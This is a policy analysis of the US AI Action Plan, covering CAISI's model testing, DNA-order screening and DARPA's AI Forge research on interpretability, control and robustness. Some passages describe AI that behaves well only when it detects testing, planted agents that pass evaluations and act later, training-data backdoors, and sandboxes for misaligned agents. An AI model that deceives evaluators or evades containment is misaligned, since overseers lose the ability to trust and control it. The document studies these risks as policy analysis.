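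Transformer also reported that the Commerce Department took the section on the three new agreements off its website in May without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. However, NIST posted the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, so either the ban did not cover Chinese models or someone made an exception. In November an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. That may be slightly overstated, since NIST has issued guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents.

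In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a contest for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it.

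This account relies partly on unnamed sources, but it fits what is known of CAISI's powers. CAISI cannot block a model. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, which suits the plan's approach because export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands. They do little about an American who misuses a model, or a model that misbehaves in its developer's laboratory.

### Staff, money and the White House

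The third action on page 22 was to recruit leading researchers. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. This turnover may discourage other researchers from taking government jobs.

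Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026. Transformer puts the year's funding at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Transformer estimates that Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, although most of the leading developers are in the United States. ABC News puts the British budget at eight times CAISI's, but it counts only the appropriation for CAISI, so the two estimates roughly agree.

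In November ABC News also reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Both are possible, and the Mythos episode suggests that distance from the White House had not given CAISI much influence. But the critics' worry is more serious while the results on American models stay secret. If CAISI published its conclusions, outsiders could notice if one disappeared.

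Trump's own view of the danger adds to the concern. He has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, an outright denial that goes further than any sentence on page 22 of his plan. But in September 2026 he obtained a voluntary accord in which the largest AI companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". The administration has not explained how it will check that they do.

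### Congress

The House Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee held a hearing on the plan on 14 January 2026. Michael Kratsios, one of the plan's three signatories, was the only witness. The House Science Committee prepared five general questions: which recommendations mattered most, what might hinder them, how Congress could help, what further laws it should pass, and how Kratsios's office was coordinating the agencies. None was about what CAISI had found in American models.

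The committee already wanted a permanent testing body. In 2024 it had passed a bill to authorise a centre like CAISI, and it noted that the plan's recommendations on evaluation matched that bill. Without such a law, a commerce secretary can change the centre's name and duties by announcement, as Lutnick did.

Several bills would change that. One is the Future of AI Innovation Act, which a bipartisan group of four senators introduced on 26 February 2026. It would write CAISI into law and require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats that use AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

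The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a similar bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer gives another reason for the withdrawal, a House rule that keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

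Obernolte's bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in American products. But the bill mostly preserves what CAISI already does, including its reliance on voluntary agreements, so a company could still refuse to hand over a model.

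A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million, and let CAISI license and oversee independent auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats objected to a provision that would override many state laws on AI, and by July the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress.

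## The American plan: biosecurity and the screening of DNA orders

The last section of the American plan, on page 23, covers companies that make DNA to order and their customers. CAISI can test what someone could learn from an AI model about making a biological weapon, but that person would still need the physical material, which laboratories often buy from these companies.

### Who is to blame, and who must act

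The White House begins by promising that AI "will unlock nearly limitless potential in biology", including cures for new diseases. It then warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules". This warning is more specific than the list of weapons on page 22 because it describes what someone might do with AI's help. But "harmful" could describe anything from a stomach bug to a virus that could start a pandemic, and the White House doesn't mention epidemics or deaths.

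The passage is about misuse by malicious people. It leaves out laboratory accidents and AI systems that act on their own. Melissa Hopkins, a policy specialist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, raised the second possibility in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. She imagined a hostile state planting an AI agent that passes official tests and later makes something dangerous for a scientist who had asked for something harmless. Screening DNA orders might catch even that, since it checks what the agent ordered as well as who the customer is.

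The first recommended action would require every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines that have "robust" screening. It also asks for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House names no lead agency and sets no date, but it goes further here than on any other danger from AI. Its tests of frontier models depend on the developers' consent, and its other calls for stricter enforcement mostly concern export controls on AI chips.

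The White House is therefore stricter with people who buy and sell DNA than with people who build AI, even though it says AI creates the new pathways. There is a reasonable case for this, because a check on the material works whichever model the buyer consulted, including one downloaded from abroad that no American agency has tested. But the policy relies heavily on one checkpoint. Apart from a general promise to evaluate models, all the measures in what the White House calls a "multi-tiered" approach deal with orders and customers.

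The White House also doesn't raise the biosecurity concern in the pages on science, where it wants automated biology laboratories and a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. It says the data would help train biological AI models. Hopkins thought the programme should exclude or secure data on pathogens that could cause epidemics, a precaution the White House doesn't mention.

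### The same action twice

The section's third and last action, to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations", repeats the last action on page 22 word for word and doesn't mention biology. An action written for this section would probably have asked for biological evaluations, so the drafters most likely assembled the plan from ready-made passages and used this one twice.

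They had plenty of material to draw on. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the plan incorporates many recommendations from more than 10,000 responses to a public consultation. Hopkins recognised several of her centre's proposals in it. The repetition could also be deliberate, to show that evaluations matter for biosecurity too. Either way, it gives CAISI no new task, and the section has only two actions of its own.

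Hopkins welcomed the repeated action but wanted CAISI to use it for pandemic-level risks first. AI companies already run many biological tests, and she doubted that a government centre could afford to do the same. She also asked CAISI to test a few specialised biological models, which are smaller than frontier models but may contain more information about dangerous biology.

### Does AI make an attack easier?

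The White House cites no evidence for its warning. According to Hopkins, general chatbots might enable more people to make a known pathogen for an attack, while models trained on biological data might help an expert design one that spreads more easily or resists existing medicines.

The most worrying evidence about chatbots comes from written tests, though answering a question about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on such questions. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

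The best evidence on the other side is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. The trial, run in the summer of 2025, gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. Some could use the AI models of the time, and the others relied on the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

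Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they didn't help at all.

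*Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, a later analysis by researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND, makes the trial's result less reassuring. It examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice contributed to the novices' failures, along with the lack of practical skill that can't be written down, which people often blame, better models could remove part of the obstacle. The models in the trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help to begin with.

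Most of the evidence on AI's use in designing biological material is about what is technically possible. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study, published in *Science* on 6 August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, and the research could lead to new treatments. The article also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, they cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

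None of this shows that AI has helped anyone carry out a biological attack. The White House's "could" is a fair summary of the evidence. The case for screening doesn't depend on stronger evidence, because screening also stops people who never used an AI model.

### How a supplier checks an order

Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, explains the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A customer sends the company a sequence, which the company checks against databases of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Verifying a customer means confirming that the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason for the order. A match alone isn't enough reason to refuse an order, because a university laboratory that studies vaccines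 may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

The companies screen the orders, sometimes with software from specialist firms. Makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, have to build the check into the machine. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks may win the order.

The screening software also needs constant maintenance. In another study in *Science*, from October 2025, researchers found in computer tests that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past existing software, according to Hindustan Times. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies issued fixes before the study came out.

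Each company sees only its own orders, so one supplier may not know that another has just turned the same customer away. In the plan's second action, the White House told its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to bring officials and companies together to develop a way of sharing data about suspicious customers. Hopkins proposed an independent database, so that suppliers could not inspect their competitors' orders. She expected Congress would have to pay for it.

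A funding condition works like a term in a contract. It lets a government control how researchers spend its money without passing a new law, but it does not apply to private companies, foreign laboratories or individuals that take no federal money. It also does not directly bind suppliers, which can lawfully stop screening and lose their federally funded customers.

The White House worded this condition broadly. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, the 2024 rules applied to DNA that researchers bought with federal life-sciences funding. The plan instead refers to "all institutions" with federal funding for scientific research of any kind. Read literally, it would require a university with such funding to use suppliers that screen orders, even for purchases made with private money.

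### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

The federal government first published voluntary advice on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The health department, HHS, issued a new version on 13 October 2023. Biden's Order 14110, signed on 30 October, made following the advice a condition of research funding. The details followed on 29 April 2024 in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Biden's officials explicitly presented the framework as a way to manage AI's risks so that the country could enjoy AI's benefits for synthetic biology.

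The framework's weak point was that suppliers attested to their own compliance with its requirements to check orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) told funded researchers that they could comply by looking for such an attestation on a supplier's website. One example, Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, is three sentences long.

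Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but did not withdraw the framework that OSTP had based on it. In March, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the White House to "preserve and reaffirm" the framework in the coming plan. Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

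That made the deadline 3 August 2025, although Hopkins gives it as 1 August. The White House published its plan on 23 July, before the revision was due. The plan's first action was not new. Hopkins points out that Order 14292 already contained both the funding condition, which it took from Biden's order, and the demand for enforcement. The Trump administration rejected Biden's approach to AI as dangerous but kept the funding condition and promised to make it stricter.

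The deadline passed without a new framework. The Congressional Research Service reported on 16 July 2026 that it could not determine whether OSTP had completed the revision, according to Legis1 (2026). Three weeks earlier, Senator Jon Ossoff had written to Kratsios about the risks AI posed in the making and sale of DNA (Ossoff, 2026).

The old framework also set 13 October 2026 as the date from which suppliers should look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they do not come from an organism on the government's lists. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that officials had not issued the guidance they had promised.

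The White House issued a replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, compared it with the 2024 framework in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers it covers | Those spending federal life-sciences money | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-sciences funding |
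| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, using a screening service that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised |
| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and, directly, from screening services |

Under the policy, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. It provides the enforcement that the White House called for in its plan more than 15 months earlier, though its formal basis is Order 14292. It covers only life-sciences funding, whereas the plan covered all scientific research.

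Officials will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's account describes reports to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could help officials connect suspicious orders from different companies. It does not mention the plan's proposed system for suppliers to warn one another.

### What specialists think of it

Biosecurity specialists have mostly approved of both the plan and the policy. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Sam Howell welcomed that biosecurity was "front-of-mind" for the administration. She also wanted the administration to monitor Chinese investment in AI-enabled biotechnology, which she feared might lead to new biological weapons. American screening of DNA orders would hardly affect China, which has its own laboratories.

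*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, reports three American researchers' views of the 2026 policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of the key wording vague and regretted that the policy applied only to researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that screening was one tool among many. She pointed out that people can alter an organism's DNA without ordering any, and that the rules for machines apply only to new ones. She wanted more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

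Endy also doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties, which are to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening services, all in a short time. NTI notes that the policy makes this work "subject to the availability of funding". NIST also houses CAISI, which is short of staff and money too, so both of the plan's main defences against biological misuse depend on the same underfunded agency.

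### Buyers without federal money

The administration knew that its funding condition did not cover buyers outside federally funded research, and Order 14292 also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days, by 1 November 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told OSTP that July that officials should approach Congress sooner, arguing that only a law could reach those buyers (*Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025)).

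Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the commerce secretary to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers, whoever pays for the order. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).

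The bills have unusual support. On 4 June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and the heads of American DNA companies in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). They warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barrier that has kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. The law was easy for the AI companies to support because it would regulate another industry, but DNA suppliers were asking for it too.

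The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* that companies meeting the screening standard would gain an advantage and those refusing would lose access to the largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might also adopt American rules to keep their American customers. That would achieve, without a treaty, some of the international adoption the White House wanted in its plan. But Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Established companies that already screen may prefer a standard they can easily meet to one that would catch more of the dangerous orders.

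Until a law passes, a supplier that sells only to private customers has little commercial reason to screen. The 2026 policy says officials should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found nothing in it to bring that about. A later president could also rewrite the policy without Congress. Neither of the two bills had become law by mid-November, and bills that don't pass before a Congress ends have to start again in the next one. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

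## The American plan: interpretability, control and robustness research

Testing models for weapons knowledge and screening DNA orders are both meant to stop people from misusing AI. On pages 9 and 10 of the American plan, the White House addresses a problem that can arise without a malicious user. The section, titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", contains five sentences of explanation and three recommended actions.

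### An argument about usefulness

The White House starts by admitting that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers know in general how a large language model works, but they often can't explain why it produced a particular output. This is because they build the model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, and nobody writes the rules that those numbers come to represent.

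The White House adds that because developers can't explain what a model did, they may find it hard to predict what it will do. This makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence, national security and other work "where lives are at stake". The White House wants the government to support the research because fundamental breakthroughs would help the country get more out of AI in such work.

The argument's weakest step is from explanation to prediction. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown them what it did. But experience is reliable only while conditions stay the same. In a war, conditions change quickly and the enemy tries to change them, so the argument is strongest for military use, which the White House cares about most.

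The White House doesn't consider the alternative of having the armed forces use these systems less until researchers understand them better. Two pages later it says the country must "aggressively adopt" AI in the military, and that the Department of Defense should move each successfully automated task to AI permanently, "as quickly as practicable". It asks for military AI to be secure and reliable, but none of its steps towards adoption has to wait for the research.

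The Bletchley Declaration cited the same premise as a reason to expect substantial risks, including catastrophic harm to the public, whereas the American plan cites it to explain why a valuable tool is hard to use. The plan says lives may be at stake but not how many, and it blames the system's unpredictability rather than criminals or a foreign state. The plan also reframes risk on page 22, but there it shifts the danger onto adversaries. Here the AI system is still the source of the problem, but the plan describes the problem as a limit on what the military can do with AI.

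### What the three fields study

The White House's first action is a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The three agencies call it AI Forge. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), defines interpretability, control and robustness, which the White House had not done, and sets five research challenges in each.

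Many current interpretability methods find only correlations. Suppose a model labels a vehicle in a photograph as hostile, and researchers notice activity in a part of the network that usually responds to gun barrels. That activity may have contributed to the label, but to prove it they would have to suppress the activity and see whether the label changed. DARPA wants such causal tests to become reliable enough to predict how a model will behave under stress. An officer could then judge when to overrule the model. A safety researcher could use the same tests to find out whether a model refuses dangerous requests only when it detects that it is being tested.

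DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques that make systems "reliably execute human intent". The agency wants models that detect when a task is beyond their abilities and ask for guidance. It also wants secure "sandboxes", which limit what an AI agent can reach, and ways to correct an agent while it is working, such as by taking away one of its tools. These techniques are the most direct remedy for loss of control, and an army also needs them because a system that misses a change of orders may kill the wrong people.

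Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working as intended under deliberate attack. An attacker might slip false examples into a model's training data, and DARPA warns that even a "trivially small" number of manipulated files can create a backdoor. Developers can't check every file in an internet-sized dataset, so DARPA wants models that stay reliable despite some bad data. Such models would stop an enemy from sabotaging a targeting system this way, and related defences could stop a terrorist from using prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

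Robustness helps least against misalignment, since a model could resist every attacker and still pursue an aim nobody intended. But a test that finds hidden behaviour an enemy planted might also find hidden behaviour that arose by itself in training.

### "AI control systems" and "use control"

The White House asks for research on "AI control systems" and, in its third action, for tests of "use control", without defining either phrase. The five sentences before "AI control systems" are about models whose behaviour is hard to predict, so the phrase does not mean AI that runs machinery, although engineers use "control system" for equipment such as an autopilot.

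In its broad sense, "control" covers anything that gets a system to do what its operator wants. Many AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to get around them. The White House probably meant the broad sense, since its plan raises the problem of unpredictable systems but never mentions systems that resist people.

DARPA also uses the broad definition, but its challenges include the narrow one. It writes that designers of a sandbox should assume that the agent inside may not be trustworthy, and gives "internal misalignment" as the main reason. It also describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a model that did well in training fails badly in a new situation, and considers what should happen if an "AI scientist exhibits rogue behavior". None of these terms appear on pages 9 and 10 of the plan.

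"Use control" most likely means limiting who can use a system and for what. In nuclear weapons policy, the term refers to measures, such as coded locks, that allow authorised use and prevent any other. The White House names the Departments of Defense and Energy, which share responsibility for the American nuclear arsenal, among the agencies for this action, though the match with the nuclear term may be a coincidence. Either way, use control addresses misuse and wouldn't stop a system from causing harm on its own during authorised use.

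### Whether the motive matters

Most of the specialists who commented on the section welcomed it. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called the research plans "great to see" and asked for work on neglected problems such as interactions among many AI agents. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* described the opacity of AI models as "a serious national security risk" and called unpredictability in defence systems unacceptable. To this group, the military justification seemed a good reason to fund the research.

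The best argument for their view is that a general and a safety researcher need many of the same answers. A system that secretly pursues its own aim is useless to an army and dangerous to the public. Armies also have opponents who look for weaknesses, so they may test more rigorously than a company selling office software. DARPA's guide supports the argument because it calls for tests that look for deception and "goal drift" and for ways to estimate "the risk of rare but catastrophic failures". DARPA also hopes to prepare for human control over "future, more capable AI systems". The programme's research list therefore names misalignment, although the White House justified the programme by its usefulness.

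This pleased some people who work on alignment. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, reprinted the launch letter from Matthew Marge, DARPA's manager for the programme. The post called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

The counterargument is that the motive affects what counts as a solution. A buyer can stop working on the problem when failures are rare enough for the job. But a misaligned system might behave well in nearly every test and go badly wrong in the one situation where it has the opportunity to do serious harm. That level of reliability would be enough for many missions but far from enough to prevent a catastrophe. DARPA also wants methods that don't slow the military down. It asks for sandboxes that guarantee containment "without degrading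 mission effectiveness", which assumes that both are possible.

The clearest example is DARPA's challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while people are using it. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make the practice secure. Someone mainly concerned about misalignment would first ask whether to allow continual learning at all, because a system that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did when evaluators tested it, but DARPA settled that question before inviting proposals.

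DARPA expects the research to speed up adoption of AI by industry and government. Each gain in reliability may therefore persuade officials to give AI a more dangerous job, so the overall risk need not fall. Even an AI system that does exactly what its operator intends can do enormous harm if the operator intends harm.

Other critics thought the section too thin. An article in Insurance Journal (2025) objected that the White House had not addressed how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would make the "Black Box problem" worse. The American Enterprise Institute listed interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" that the plan overlooks, although the plan has a section on the subject. The institute argued more broadly that such risks may need more active federal involvement.

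The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had more specifically proposed that the government favour interpretable AI when it buys systems, especially for high-stakes uses. This would give companies a commercial reason to do the research themselves. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House does attach a condition to government purchases. It wants agencies to buy large language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It sets no such condition for interpretability, even for systems on which lives depend.

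Judging by the evidence so far, the military motive hasn't kept misalignment off the research agenda. It has more influence on which remedies sponsors will accept and whether anyone would delay using a system that researchers still don't understand.

### AI Forge by late 2026

DARPA and its partners held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on the list of challenges. DARPA launched the programme on 1 June, more than ten months after the White House asked for it, and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. Universities do the programme's research, and AI companies provide models, computing power and advice.

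The nonprofit Riverside Research handles the applications, and a Governing Council picks the winners. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists the government sponsors on its page *About AI Forge*. They include the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command as well as DARPA, NSF and CAISI. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, and national laboratories can't take part. Winning teams have 12 months to finish and should normally release their results under open-source licences, so anyone could use a good method for testing or containing an AI system. This is an advantage over CAISI's evaluations of American models, whose results are mostly secret.

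AI Forge's budget is small. DARPA had told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, not counting cloud computing. The only total available is "$40 million", from a War Department press release republished in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The release doesn't state the period or who pays. That total would cover about 26 projects at the cap if all the money went to universities, but it is still more than twice CAISI's estimated funding for fiscal year 2026. NSF's share may be at risk, because the president's 2027 budget request would cut the foundation by more than half if Congress approved it, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?*.

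By the end of November there were no results to judge. On 26 August, after applications for the first cycle had closed, GovSignals' page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. No winner seems to have been made public since then, and teams that started in the autumn of 2026 would have until the autumn of 2027 to finish. On 25 November the website still gave 23 October as the release date for the next cycle's schedule.

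The research list had changed by then, since DARPA revises it every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in place of the original 15, and a fourth field, AI assurance, which covers whether people can justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One of the new control challenges, "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation", concerns AI that carries out research by itself. The question for the whole control field is whether people can keep "effective authority over agents" as automated AI capabilities grow. Both the challenge and the field's question are much closer to the worry about loss of control than anything the White House wrote on page 9.

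*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a separate DARPA programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, whose logical steps people can check. Interpretability researchers try to explain an opaque model after someone has built it, whereas CLARA's researchers would build parts of the system so that they come with an explanation. Daigle doesn't connect CLARA with the White House plan.

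### The hackathon and the Strategic Plan

The White House's third action was for the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners to coordinate an "AI hackathon initiative". The initiative would recruit people from American universities to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security vulnerabilities. Breaking Defense described such events as "basically open invitations" to outside experts. They can be cheap and quick, and outsiders may try things that a developer's own staff would not. The White House named no lead agency or date, and it didn't specify which systems participants would test or whether developers would have to fix what they found. DARPA's guide to AI Forge doesn't mention the hackathon. Other agencies may have held one, but this remains to be checked.

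The second action was to prioritize "fundamental advancements" in the three fields in the next National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. OSTP, the White House's science office, leads work on the plan, which guides federal agencies' research spending but provides no funding. The first plan came out in 2016, and the 2019 edition, from Trump's first term, already listed the safety and security of AI systems among its strategies. In July 2025 the White House called the new edition "forthcoming".

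In the passage just before the one on interpretability, the White House also asks for the National AI R&D Strategic Plan to give priority to new "paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". The two priorities may conflict. Researchers have developed many interpretability methods on today's language models, and some of them could be useless on a new kind of system. If agencies fund both, people may end up understanding a smaller share of what the best systems do, even as interpretability research improves. The White House doesn't rank the two priorities or suggest how to divide the money.

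We have also not checked whether OSTP has since published the Strategic Plan, or how it treats interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA did not list the Strategic Plan among the sources for its June 2026 guide, which draws on the Action Plan, the January workshop and conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

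## The American plan: secure design and response to AI incidents

The research that DARPA sponsors may take years to produce better methods, and companies and agencies are already using AI. The American plan covers the protection of the systems they use on pages 18 and 19, in its infrastructure pillar. Three short sections recommend eight actions on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, AI that is "secure by design", and the government's response to AI incidents.

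### AI as the target

The White House says that as AI gets better at writing software, its "utility as tools of both cyber offense and defense will expand". This acknowledges that people can use AI to do harm, but the rest of the plan's paragraph is about defence. Many owners of critical infrastructure have little money, and the White House expects AI tools to help them "stay ahead of emerging threats". That is optimistic, because attackers can use AI too and a small water company will probably be among the last to buy the defensive tools.

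The plan's next paragraph covers attacks on AI systems themselves. Using AI in critical infrastructure "exposes those AI systems to adversarial threats", so the White House wants every safety-critical or homeland security use to rely on systems that are secure by design, meaning that engineers build in protection from the start rather than adding it after a break-in. If a water company used AI to set chlorine doses, for example, its engineers might check where the training data came from, cap the dose the system can choose, and install an alarm that sounds when its accuracy changes.

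The White House names three kinds of attack: data poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy attacks. Data poisoning, which DARPA also warns about, is tampering with training data. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a finished system, such as a road sign with stickers on it that a driverless car misreads. In a privacy attack, someone questions a model to extract personal or secret information from its training data. The White House writes that poisoning and privacy attacks put a system's "performance at risk", which is imprecise because a model can leak secrets while performing well.

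Each of the plan's examples involves a hostile actor. The remedies are broader, since an alarm for "performance shifts" would also go off if a sensor wore out or the model began to behave in a way nobody intended. But the White House recommends no action that would make a power or water company install such an alarm, and its two actions on secure design concern only the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

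### "If systems fail"

The White House opens the section on incident response by writing that, as AI spreads, prudent planning should ensure that "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". The sentence does not mention an attacker. It covers accidental failures and would also cover failures caused by a misaligned model, though nothing suggests that the White House had misalignment in mind.

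It is also one of the few places in the plan where the harm could be catastrophic, since a long blackout in a cold winter could kill many people. But the preparations are for smaller incidents. The standards, playbooks and "fly-away kits" (portable equipment that a response team takes to the site of a breach) suit one damaged organisation at a time. The plan doesn't address what would happen if a hundred utilities had bought the same model and it failed in all of them on the same day, or who would then be in charge.

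The White House asks for AI to be added to "existing incident response doctrine", but some specialists read more into the section. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised it as preparation for "an AI emergency". Joe O'Brien of IAPS linked it to his institute's earlier call for a "nervous system" in government that would detect AI threats and guide the response to a crisis. The actions could grow into that.

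### What became of the eight actions

| Recommended action | Who leads | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a centre for sharing information on AI threats (AI-ISAC) | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | No launch found; still a draft memo in February 2026 |
| Issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | Partly done, through voluntary guidance |
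| Pass on known AI vulnerabilities from agencies to companies | Not named | Partly done, for software flaws that AI finds |
| Refine the Pentagon's AI frameworks and toolkits | Department of Defense | Still to be checked |
| Publish a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence | Still to be checked |
| Include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams | NIST | Partly done, through guidance on incidents |
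| Add AI to the federal playbooks for cyber incidents | Not named; the playbooks belong to CISA | Still to be checked; a related working group exists |
| Encourage sharing of AI vulnerability information under Executive Order 14306 | Defense, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence | Still to be checked |

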